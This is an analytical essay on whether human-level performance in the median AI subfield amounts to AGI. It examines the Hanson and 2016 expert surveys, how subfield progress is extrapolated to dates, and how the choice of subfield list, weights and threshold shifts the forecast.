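# Does human-level performance in the median subfield of AI amount to artificial general intelligence?

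## What the criterion says and where it comes from

The median-subfield criterion is a rule for dating the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence (HLAI). AI research divides into subfields with their own tasks, such as speech recognition, machine translation and robotic grasping. Under the criterion, human-level AI arrives on the day when half of these subfields have reached roughly human ability at their tasks. The criterion comes from *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, a 2020 web page from AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. Asya Bergal was the page's primary author.

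Bergal used two surveys in which AI researchers judged how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered over a number of years. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, ran one informally, and AI Impacts ran the other in 2016. Bergal states the two assumptions needed to turn these judgements into a date for human-level AI: AI will keep progressing at the average rate people have observed so far, and human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. The first assumption gives a date for each subfield, and the second takes the median of those dates as the date for AI as a whole. A reader who thinks progress is speeding up can reject the first and keep the second, so the two need separate examination.

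Bergal calls AI Impacts' assumptions simplistic and the extrapolated dates an imperfect proxy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and she gives two ways the proxy could fail. A few subfields might reach human level much earlier than the others, and people might count the resulting system as AGI, in which case AGI would arrive before the median date. Or subfields that matter for AGI might not exist yet, so that no survey respondent works in them, and AGI could arrive long after the median date for existing subfields. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the median is neither an earliest nor a latest date for AGI unless someone rules out one of them.

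The list also leaves out some subfields. The 2016 survey went only to machine-learning researchers, and none of its respondents named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation (the study of how to store facts in a form that a program can reason with), although Hanson's respondents included specialists in both. Bergal notes that the 2016 survey may therefore have missed areas that turn out to matter for fully human-level ability.

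She gives no reason for the figure of one half. The median is a sensible summary of researchers' answers because a few implied waits of more than a thousand years, which would have greatly inflated an average. But this has no bearing on whether a machine becomes generally intelligent once it reaches human-level performance in half of the subfields.

### Subfield, human level, AGI

In the 2016 survey, researchers named the AI research area they had worked in for the longest time, and that area counted as their subfield. Human level was the point at which AI software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". This standard covers only the subfield's own tasks, so speech recognition meets it when software transcribes about as well as people do, even if that software can do nothing else. The definition also doesn't require a single program. Two subfields could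 reach human level through two unrelated programs, which someone would still have to combine.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the answers Hanson collected, in which researchers placed their subfields very far apart on this scale. Boi Faltings, asked in 2013 about constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in timetabling), said the subfield was already past human level twenty years earlier. Aaron Dollar, asked in 2014 about robotic grasping, thought twenty years of work had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level.

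AGI is harder to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The shared idea is that an AGI has the breadth of human cognitive ability, whereas a chess program has only a small part of it.

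Later definitions draw the line in different places. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, sets it at most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken of pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reviews several such definitions and rejects them, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general. It also objects that Hassabis's definition seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. That objection affects any count of subfields, because on that reading robotic grasping, the second-slowest subfield in Hanson's table, would be excluded.

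AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and warns that people use the phrase both for a machine that does so at any price and for one that costs no more than a human. The group's surveys use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification. HLMI requires only that machines could do the work, whether or not anyone employs them. Sarma and colleagues report that respondents to a single survey gave a median date for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation can be fully automated, 69 years later than for HLMI.

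The median-subfield criterion seems to fit these definitions poorly. On the median date, by construction, about half of the subfields are still short of human level, so a machine that could do nearly everything a human can do would not yet exist. AI Impacts also reports a looser notion that would fit better, from a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. On this notion, a machine is "competitive with a human" if it has some superhuman talents but lacks some human skills. The group's organisers set the notion aside as hard to define in a meaningful way, observing that if the test is what a buyer will pay, a microscope may already be superhuman. The median-subfield criterion is in effect a version of this notion that counts subfields instead of using price. It has the same difficulty, because a machine could match people in half of the subfields and still lack whatever made human-level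 AI worth forecasting.

### Four medians

The word "median" has four uses in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

The criterion uses the median date across subfields, but the figures AI Impacts published are medians across respondents. Bergal extrapolated each respondent's answer to a date and took the median of those dates, so a subfield with ten respondents counted ten times and a subfield with none did not count. Many respondents had named "machine learning" or "deep learning", which is the whole field or most of it. The median respondent would match the median subfield if each subfield had exactly one respondent. Otherwise, the published dates only approximate what the criterion would give, even for someone who accepts both assumptions.

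A third median refers to the skill of human workers. In a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, Muehlhauser defined HLMI as a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do them, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. Here the median sets how well the machine must do a job, while the 95% sets how many jobs it must do that well. AI Impacts' criterion instead uses the median to set how many subfields must reach the required level, which it describes only as "roughly human".

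Burnell and colleagues also use the median human, and they require complete coverage. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to test systems against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. One profile they highlight is a system above the sample median in all ten faculties, which they take to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system need not match half the people in all ten at once. If the faculties varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would fall below the median in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half.

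Forecasts also use a median date, the year by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050. This result involves two medians, one within each respondent's probabilities and one across respondents, and neither is taken over subfields. A forecaster can give 2045 as the median date while believing that AGI requires every human ability.

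### Hanson's own position

The method is Hanson's, but AI Impacts added the rule. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI and asked how far the field had come in twenty years compared with how far it had to go. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he estimated that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that if that figure was typical of AI, human level was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. His argument did not use a median or include a rule about how many subfields a human-level AI needs.

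Twenty years divided by 5–10% is two to four centuries. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of emulated human brains, Hanson gives this as the time half of the subfields would take to reach human level. He adds that a human-level AI "probably requires human level abilities in most AI subfields", so a broadly capable AI would probably take longer. He therefore treats the median date as a lower bound, whereas AI Impacts used it as the estimate for human-level AI.

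Hanson doesn't say what share of subfields he means by "most", so it is unclear how much later his own date would be. If he means a bare majority, it would be only slightly later, since among 42 subfields the twenty-second would have to reach human level instead of the twenty-first. His "even longer" would mean much longer only if he means well over half, or if the subfields past the midpoint reach human level very slowly.

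Hanson explained why he wants the criterion to cover most subfields in an interview with Bergal and Robert Long, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He thinks minds are clever because they contain many tools, each useful over a limited range. He argues that in industry, schooling and business, most of the value lies in a great number of specific tools and rather little in the most general ones, and he sees no good reason to expect intelligence to differ. If he is right, mastering a few subfields would not be enough to produce general intelligence. He attributes the opposite expectation to 1960s researchers who thought that a machine able to play chess could surely do anything. He says that as researchers gain experience of the variety of problems, they learn to list the simplifications that made a particular success possible.

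Hanson and anyone who expects AGI well before the median date disagree mainly about that picture of intelligence. He grants that a few large discoveries could still remain to be made, and says that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system would shift his view.

In the same interview he defends the survey question by arguing that researchers who forecast AI in general answer from simple abstract theories, while someone who has spent twenty years on one set of problems is painfully aware of what remains unsolved. This supports trusting the subfield estimates, but it doesn't settle how to combine them. A person could accept every number in Hanson's table and still think that AGI requires human-level performance in a tenth of the subfields, or in all of them.

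### The criterion in symbols

Take a list of $n$ subfields and let $T_i$ be the date on which subfield $i$ reaches human level. The median-subfield criterion is

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \operatorname{median}(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n).$$

The all-domains rule, on which AGI requires human level in everything on the list, replaces the median with the maximum:

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max_i T_i.$$

HLMI has this form because it requires AI to do every task. *A Definition of AGI* also has it, since it scores systems from 0% to 100% and counts only 100% as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats psychometric definitions of this kind as requiring parity across the full cognitive profile. Under a maximum, AGI arrives only when AI reaches human level in its slowest domain, and by then it will be far above people in many of the others. Muehlhauser makes this point about occupations,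 writing that AI will probably be vastly superhuman at many of them by the time it reaches human level in the last one.

A third possibility is that certain groups of subfields are enough, whatever happens elsewhere. Call such a group a sufficient set $S$, and write $\mathcal{S}$ for the collection of all of them. Each set is complete when its slowest member arrives, and AGI comes with the first set to be complete:

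$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \min_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \; \max_{i \in S} T_i.$$

The sets that belong in $\mathcal{S}$ may depend on why one is asking. Muehlhauser suggests that someone worried about losing control of AI might track only a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis.

The third formula contains the first two as special cases. If only the full list is sufficient, it reduces to the maximum. If any half of the list is sufficient (or any bare majority, when $n$ is odd), it gives the median. Hanson's view corresponds to any sufficiently large majority. An ability in every sufficient set is required, so AGI cannot arrive before it does. The median-subfield criterion thus rests on the strong claim that abilities are interchangeable, so that speech recognition can substitute for robotic grasping and vice versa.

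The date assigned to AGI can depend heavily on the criterion used. Suppose that five subfields reach human level in 2030, 2035, 2050, 2080 and 2200. The median is 2050 and the maximum is 2200, but if the first two subfields form a sufficient set, the date is 2035. Delaying the last subfield until 2500 moves the maximum by three centuries and leaves the median unchanged. The median does change if the list of subfields changes. Adding two overlooked subfields that reach human level in 2100 and 2150 to the original five moves it to 2080. If the earliest of the original five is instead divided into three specialties that all reach human level in 2030, the median moves to 2035, although no machine has become more capable.

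The criterion therefore leans on four premises:

1. Researchers can list and count the subfields. Without a settled list there is no middle item, and splitting or merging entries moves the date.
2. The subfields reach human level close together. If all the $T_i$ fall within a few years, the median and the maximum nearly agree, and so does any threshold between them.
3. No small group of subfields is enough for AGI. If one is, and it is complete early, AGI comes before the median date.
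4. None of the missing abilities is indispensable. These include the subfields still below human level on the median date as well as any ability that no subfield yet studies.

Bergal's two caveats are doubts about the third and fourth premises. Even if both premises hold, they do not show that one half is the right fraction. If AGI required any four fifths of the subfields, no small group would be enough and no particular ability would be indispensable, but the median date would still be too early. Only the second premise addresses this problem, because it implies that the wait from one half to four fifths is short.

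## How two surveys turned subfield progress into a date

Hanson's survey implies human-level AI in 2392 and the 2016 survey implies 2056, although both dates are extrapolated from the same kind of answer. Some of the gap comes from differences in the respondents and in the wording of the question.

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson collected answers in person from people he happened to meet at conferences, workshops and private meetings, and added the answers to a blog post as he got them. He explains there that he wanted people to judge twenty years of progress in a field as researchers had conceived it at the start, because anyone looking back can pick out an area where progress has been great. He got about fifteen usable answers, including one from Timothy Meese, who studies early visual processing in humans, and one from Margaret Boden, who answered for no particular subfield. Peter Norvig's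 answer couldn't be reduced to a percentage. He thought speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that answering deeper questions still had far to go, and that search engines already far surpassed people at recalling relevant pages.

The 2016 survey was larger and more systematic. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran it with three collaborators, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the main results. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the team wanted forecasts of human-level AI by three routes, to reduce the noise from any one way of asking. Two were direct questions about dates or probabilities. The third was Hanson's method, which the team called an outside view because it works from past progress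 rather than asking people to imagine the future. Only about a third of the respondents answered these subfield questions. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, three blocks of questions are all numbered "4 of 7", so each person apparently received only one of them.

In the subfield block, respondents first said how many years they had worked in their area. The block then described three levels of progress: A, where the area was when the respondent started working in it; B, where it was at the time of the survey; and C, where it would need to be to count as human level. Respondents gave the percentage of the distance from A to C that the area had covered so far. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area, or about the same in both.

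The 2016 question differs from Hanson's in two ways. Hanson always asked about progress over twenty years, while the 2016 survey asked about however long the respondent had worked in the area. The 2016 survey also didn't tell respondents to use an old definition of their area, so it didn't guard against the selection effect that worried Hanson.

### From a fraction to a date

Suppose that a researcher, asked in year $y$, says that a subfield has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance to human level in $t$ years. At a constant rate the whole distance takes $t/f$ years, of which $t$ have already passed. The subfield therefore reaches human level in the year

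$$T = y + \frac{t}{f} - t.$$

AI Impacts counted from 2020, so it also subtracted the years between the question and 2020. Melanie Mitchell told Hanson in 2012 that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way in twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 20/0.05 = 400 years, which leaves 380 years from 2012, or 372 from 2020, and gives a date of 2392.

The calculation divides by the fraction, so when the fraction is small, a small change in it moves the date a lot. The wait from 2012 would have been 313 years if Mitchell had said 6%, and 480 years if she had said 4%. Nobody can judge the state of analogical reasoning to within one percentage point, so the extrapolated date of 2392 is much less precise than it looks.

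AI Impacts lists Hanson's answers with the year in which he added each one. Applying the formula to all of them gives these dates:

| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied date of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | more than all of it | before 1993 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | more than all of it | by 1996 |
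| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 2195 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Probability-related areas | Conference veterans, 2012 | 5–10% | 2192–2392 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 2394 |
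| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | 2395 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | 2395 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | after 3993 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3994 |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5997 |

The median of the fifteen dates, the eighth, is 2392, and AI Impacts gives it as the figure for the whole survey. Using the earliest date instead would have put human-level AI in the past, and using the latest would put it some 3,600 years after the median.

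Raising the threshold from one half to four fifths, or twelve of the fifteen entries, moves the date by only four years, to 2396. Hanson, who treats the median date as a lower bound, could therefore require a large majority with little effect on the date. Requiring a thirteenth entry would add another sixteen centuries. Below the midpoint the date moves more gradually, and requiring six of the fifteen (40%) gives 2196. The date is stable just above one half because five people answered exactly 5%. Since 5% is a natural round number for "not very far", it would be unwise to read much into that stability.

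### What the 2016 answers gave

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, covering 42 reported subfields, and published medians for the whole sample and for several groups within it.

| Group of respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
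| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Broad answers, such as "machine learning" | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow answers, such as "robotics" | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

Hanson suggested the breakdown by experience. When Bergal asked him in early 2020 why his survey implied much longer waits, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Restricting the 2016 sample in the same way raises the median from 36 to 142 years, but that figure comes from eight people and is still 230 years short of Hanson's 372. The rest of the difference may come from his instruction to use old definitions, the different mix of subfields, or chance.

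The length of a researcher's experience affects the date because the formula treats progress as linear. Suppose a subfield stood at zero in 1996, had covered 10% of the distance by 2006 and 40% by 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 reports 40% in twenty years, which implies thirty more years. One who started in 2006 reports a third of the remaining distance in ten years (30 of 90 percentage points), which implies twenty more. They agree on every fact about the subfield, but their dates differ by a decade because the newcomer has seen only the faster period. If progress had been constant, they would have given the same date.

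So the pattern from 24 to 86 to 142 years could mean that progress sped up. In support of this, 67% of the 2016 respondents said their subfield had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, as did four of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point. Bergal also allows that less experienced researchers may overrate the progress made since they arrived. If the acceleration is real and continues, even the newcomers' dates are too late, but if the recent pace is a temporary burst, the veterans' longer estimates are the better guide.

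People who answered for machine learning as a whole gave a median date 12 years earlier than people who answered for a single branch. Bergal notes that this is the reverse of what one might expect. If the whole field reaches human level only when all its branches have, its date should be no earlier than that of the slowest branch. One possible explanation is that people who called their area "deep learning" had mostly entered it recently, and the formula gives recent entrants short waits. The published medians don't separate experience from breadth, so they can't confirm this. A robotics specialist may also have a definite list of unsolved tasks in mind, while someone asked about machine learning in general does not.

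The sizes of these two groups also don't match the sizes of the experience groups. The groups with under and over ten years' experience contain 69 and 38 people, for a total of 107. The broad and narrow groups contain 69 and 70, for a total of 139, although each answer should be either broad or narrow. Either one of the numbers is wrong or some people are counted in both the broad and narrow groups. It is therefore unclear how much the broad answers affected the overall median, and a count of subfields shouldn't include them at all. The 44 years from the narrow answers is the published figure that best fits the median-subfield criterion.

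### Counting people instead of subfields

Even that figure is a median over respondents. Suppose a subfield with six researchers will reach human level in 2040, one with two researchers in 2070, and one with a single researcher in 2300. The median respondent gives 2040, but the median subfield reaches human level in 2070. If researchers crowd into areas that are advancing quickly, which seems likely, counting people will tend to give a date that is too early. Correcting this in the 2016 data would require grouping the answers by subfield and taking one date from each, which can't be done from the published medians alone.

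Hanson's answers can be grouped by subfield because AI Impacts lists them individually. Constraint satisfaction and language each appear twice, and Boden's answer doesn't belong to a subfield. Merging the duplicates and leaving out Boden gives twelve subfields with a median date of 2393. The correction is tiny, again because so many of the answers were 5%. That doesn't mean it would be tiny for the 2016 survey, where 107 people shared 42 subfields.

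Bergal also departs from the criterion by excluding answers of 100% or more. She wanted to know how much progress remained in subfields that had not yet reached human level. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but the criterion is met when half of all subfields are at human level, and finished subfields count towards that half. Of all 111 answers in order of date, the median is the 56th, and dropping the four earliest makes it the 58th. In Hanson's table, leaving out the two constraint-satisfaction entries keeps the median fraction at 5% and moves the median date from 2392 to 2394.

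The effect was therefore small in both surveys, but it would grow if AI Impacts repeated the exercise over the decades with the same exclusion. Each subfield would drop out on reaching human level, and the median would then come from the slower ones that remained. Even after half of the subfields had reached human level, the calculation would still give a future date for human-level AI, and this would continue until the last subfield reached it, so the exclusion would turn the median-subfield criterion into the all-domains rule.

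### If progress is not linear

Bergal's first assumption, that AI keeps advancing at its average past rate, may imply an enormous increase in computation. In the twenty years before Hanson began asking, the computation available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If that growth helped to produce the 5% that people reported, extrapolating the 5% in a straight line also means extrapolating the growth. Suppose computation continues to become ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, and spending on the largest training run (the computation used to produce a single AI model) grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year. Over 372 years, cheaper computation contributes a factor of about $10^{48}$ and higher spending a factor of more than $10^5$, so the largest training run would use over $10^{53}$ times as much computation as in 2020.

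This is far beyond any plausible estimate of the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, and probably beyond what physics allows. It is hard to believe that AI needs so much more than evolution did. The better conclusion is that people's sense of the fraction covered rises unevenly as resources grow, with most of the apparent progress coming near the end. Chimpanzees, for example, appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed, and their brains are within a factor of ten of ours in size, yet few researchers would describe a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level.

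The argument is strongest against the longest wait. At the same growth rates, 142 years implies about $10^{20}$ times more computation, and 36 years implies about $10^5$ times more, which is not absurd. The argument has less force for someone who thinks researchers wouldn't know how to build a general intelligence even with unlimited computing power. Hanson seems willing to accept much of the implication. He has converted three centuries of remaining progress into about twenty doublings of the world economy, which a faster-growing economy would complete sooner.

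The straight line seems to have been wrong at least for language. Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's implies 2196. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 81% of the researchers they asked in late 2023 thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. This is another forecast, and talking like an expert is only part of language processing, but 2043 is 50 years before the earlier extrapolated date.

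This doesn't affect the second assumption, but it does change how much depends on the choice of threshold. For example, suppose every subfield scores 1 at the start of the twenty years and 1,000 at human level, and its score grows by a constant percentage each year. A subfield that has covered 5% of the distance in those twenty years then has a score of about 51. Reaching 51 takes 57% of the time needed to reach 1,000, so the whole distance takes 35 years and 15 remain, compared with 380 if progress is linear. For a subfield at 20%, the remaining wait falls from 80 years to 6, and for one at 0.5%, it falls from 3,980 years to 57.

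The subfields finish in the same order as before, but the gap between the median answer and the slowest shrinks from 3,600 years to about 42. The factor of 1,000 is arbitrary, and these waits are not forecasts. They do show that the spread in Hanson's table comes partly from assuming linear progress, and that anyone who rejects that assumption has some reason to expect the median and the maximum to be closer together. How close depends on whether the subfields share a growth curve, which neither survey asked about.

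### The match with the direct forecast

AI Impacts points out that the 36-year figure gives the same date as the 2016 survey's direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years of 2016, or by 2056. Two independent methods that reach the same date would normally support each other, and this would count in favour of the median-subfield criterion.

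But the direct question had several versions, and the answers to only one of them match the extrapolation. AI Impacts reports that people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, which puts the even-odds date later than 2056. People asked first about particular occupations, and then about the automation of all occupations, gave a 50% chance of full automation in 90 years, by 2106. When this question asked for probabilities by fixed dates, the median was 3% within 50 years. Bergal acknowledges that the other ways of asking were less consistent with the extrapolation. The extrapolated figure is no more stable, ranging from 24 to 142 years depending on whose answers one counts, so some extrapolated figure was likely to match some direct answer.

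A more serious difficulty is that the two 2056s are dates for different events. HLMI covers every task, so its date is when machines surpass people at the last one. The extrapolated date is a median, so half of the respondents' areas would still be short of human level in 2056, and four of the 107 answers imply waits of more than a thousand years. Machines can't beat people at every task while falling short of them in some areas of AI research, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong as it stands. Perhaps the slow subfields will reach human level much sooner than a straight line implies, or perhaps people who answered the HLMI question weren't really thinking about every task. Either way, the agreement between the dates is poor evidence that general intelligence arrives with the median subfield. If the direct forecast of HLMI is right, all the subfields will be at human level by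 2056 and the median one will get there earlier, by an amount that can't be worked out from either figure.

Two later surveys gave AI Impacts a chance to see whether the match would recur. The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the subfield questions almost word for word, under the heading "HLMI Outside view". The survey drew 738 responses, and its published results give a direct forecast of about 37 years to HLMI but no date extrapolated from subfields. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones and also gives no such date. In their paper on that survey, Grace and colleagues report on the area question only that most respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in their area. AI Impacts released anonymised data from both surveys, but the published extrapolation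 still rests on the 107 answers from 2016.

Grace and colleagues' direct forecast, which combines all the versions of the HLMI question, gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. A new extrapolation might or might not have shifted similarly. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years. For someone with that much experience, an answer of 10% implies human level in 2068 and an answer of 25% implies 2038. The result would therefore depend heavily on how newcomers judged a short and unusually eventful period.

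## What counts as a subfield, and when it has reached human level

Researchers in both surveys named their own subfields, so nobody decided how finely to divide AI before counting the parts. Splitting a subfield can move the median by many years. Suppose AI has five subfields, which reach human level in 2030 (language), 2032, 2045, 2060 and 2070. The median is 2045. Now split language into translation, summarisation, question answering and dialogue, all of which still reach human level in 2030. The list now has eight entries, and the middle two are 2030 and 2032, so the median falls to 2031 and human-level AI by this measure arrives fourteen years earlier.

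Splitting the slowest subfield into four moves the median in the other direction, to 2065. Two people could therefore agree on when each subfield will reach human level and still disagree by 34 years about when AI as a whole will, because one listed language tasks in more detail and the other listed robotics tasks in more detail.

The all-domains rule avoids this difficulty. If a subfield is finished when its last part is finished, splitting it leaves the latest date at 2070. Only an ability missing from the list can change the maximum. Both the maximum and the median require a complete list, but the median also requires a reason to prefer one division over another.

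Dividing every subfield equally finely doesn't solve the problem, because the parts of a real subfield don't all reach human level at the same time. Suppose each of the five has two parts, one that reaches human level on the date given above and one that gets there ten years sooner. The median of the ten dates is 2040. Dividing every subfield into the same number of parts can make the median earlier but never later, because no part can reach human level after the whole does. A finer list therefore tends to give an earlier date, and it is hard to say where the dividing should stop.

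### What the researchers listed

AI Impacts reports 42 subfields for the 2016 survey but names only 25 of them. Vision appears four times, as "Image Processing", "Image processing", "Computer vision" and "Visual perception", and "Deep learning" appears again as "Deep neural networks". Many other entries are methods, such as graphical models or manifold learning (finding simple structure in data with many variables). A specialist can say whether manifold learning has improved, but human level is hard to define for it because people don't do manifold learning. On a generous count, ten of the 25 names describe a human activity, or seven if the four vision entries are merged.

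This is a reasonable way to list research areas. A research area needs people with shared methods, a place to publish, and funding, and a mathematical technique can attract these as easily as a human ability can. But a list made this way will have more entries on topics that get more research.

The imbalance between abilities is large, judging by the evidence experts gathered for the AI capability scales published in 2025 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found thousands of tests and roughly 40 types of task for language, and drew on a database of more than 600 applications for vision. They identified 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation (handling objects), none of which fully covered the harder levels. They found relatively few tests of social interaction and no comprehensive test of creativity. If each type of task that researchers study counted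 as a subfield, language and vision would largely determine the median, and social interaction would hardly affect it.

### Would weights help?

Anyone who wants to say how much of human ability machines have matched has to decide how to divide up the abilities and how much each one matters. There is no agreed answer to either question. Weights make the second decision explicit and reduce the damage from the first. Give each subfield a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted median is the first date by which subfields with at least half the total weight have reached human level:

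$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{i:\,T_i \le t} w_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\}.$$

If language has a weight of 1/5 and each of its four parts gets 1/20, splitting it leaves the median at 2045. But the date then depends on the weights. The invented percentages below show how much the choice of weights could matter for the same five subfields.

| Date of human level | Equal weights | Weights by number of researchers | Weights by wages paid |
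|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (language) | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| 2032 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2045 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 2060 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2070 | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| **Weighted median** | **2045** | **2030** | **2060** |

Weighting subfields by their number of researchers assumes that people work on abilities in proportion to their importance for general intelligence. AI Impacts' published medians use this weighting by default, because they count respondents. But researchers also choose an area for other reasons, such as how fast it is moving and who will pay for the work. They may also leave an area once it is solved, in which case an ability would lose weight because machines had mastered it.

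Weighting by economic value has the advantage that wages are measurable, but wages reflect an ability's scarcity as well as its importance. Nearly everyone can recognise a face or follow a conversation, so these abilities earn little on their own, yet few jobs can be done without them. Automating an ability would also lower its price, so the weights would change while the forecaster was using them.

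There may also be no single set of economic weights. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) calculates the gap between AI's capabilities and what each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for work that needs contextual judgement and an understanding of other people. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics. The measure is useful for seeing which jobs AI might change. Getting one date for AGI from it would require averaging over occupations, and the average would change whenever the mix of jobs did.

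The remaining option is to base the weights on a theory of cognition, giving more weight to abilities that support many others. This comes closest to what a definition of general intelligence needs, but it requires assuming that abilities depend on one another in machines as they do in people. A program might learn some law without being able to hold a conversation, though a person who couldn't converse would struggle to. Using equal weights also requires an assumption, that the list divides cognition into equally important parts.

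### Lists from outside AI research

*A Definition of AGI* bases its ten domains on a list of abilities from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. Psychometricians drew up the list for another purpose, so at least AI researchers' interests didn't shape it. But psychometricians group abilities by which test scores rise and fall together from person to person, so they can find only abilities in which people differ. Almost any adult can pick up a cup or tell a dog from a cat, so scores on tests of these skills would vary little. The list may therefore give such skills little space, even though they may be very difficult for a machine.

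O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, provides a much longer list. *Global Automation Atlas* takes 18,797 standardised tasks from it, so the median task would be the 9,399th to reach human level. With so many tasks, splitting one makes no visible difference to the median. But if the database's writers split office work into finer tasks than farm work, office work would have more influence on the median, and this would be hard to notice.

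People in the same occupation also do different tasks depending on how developed their country's economy is, so *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) combines surveys of workers in 53 countries. A median over O*NET tasks describes work in the United States, and the date when AI reaches human level at the median task could be different for Indian or Nigerian jobs. It would be odd if the arrival of general intelligence depended on which country's jobs were measured.

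The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) describes AI in terms of a small number of human abilities rather than tasks, for two reasons. Tasks number in the thousands or tens of thousands, too many for anyone to understand as a description of AI, and most combine several abilities that AI may affect differently. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed nine scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (level 5).

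The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) gives ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Basis for the rating | What level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have wide knowledge but invent facts and reason unreliably | Style, tone and humour, and learning any language from little data |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models remember well but have no body or sense of identity | Fitting into any social setting |
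| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners excel in narrow domains, and language models are brittle | Solving unstructured problems across many fields |
| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing program AlphaZero finds surprising strategies | Work that matches that of world-class creators |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models monitor their own understanding but struggle with unfamiliar material | Managing complex trade-offs, with accurate self-assessment |
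| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models generalise from stored knowledge but don't learn in real time | Human-like flexibility and efficiency in learning |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance | Human performance in all the conditions people meet |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work in controlled factories | The efficiency of a skilled human in any environment |
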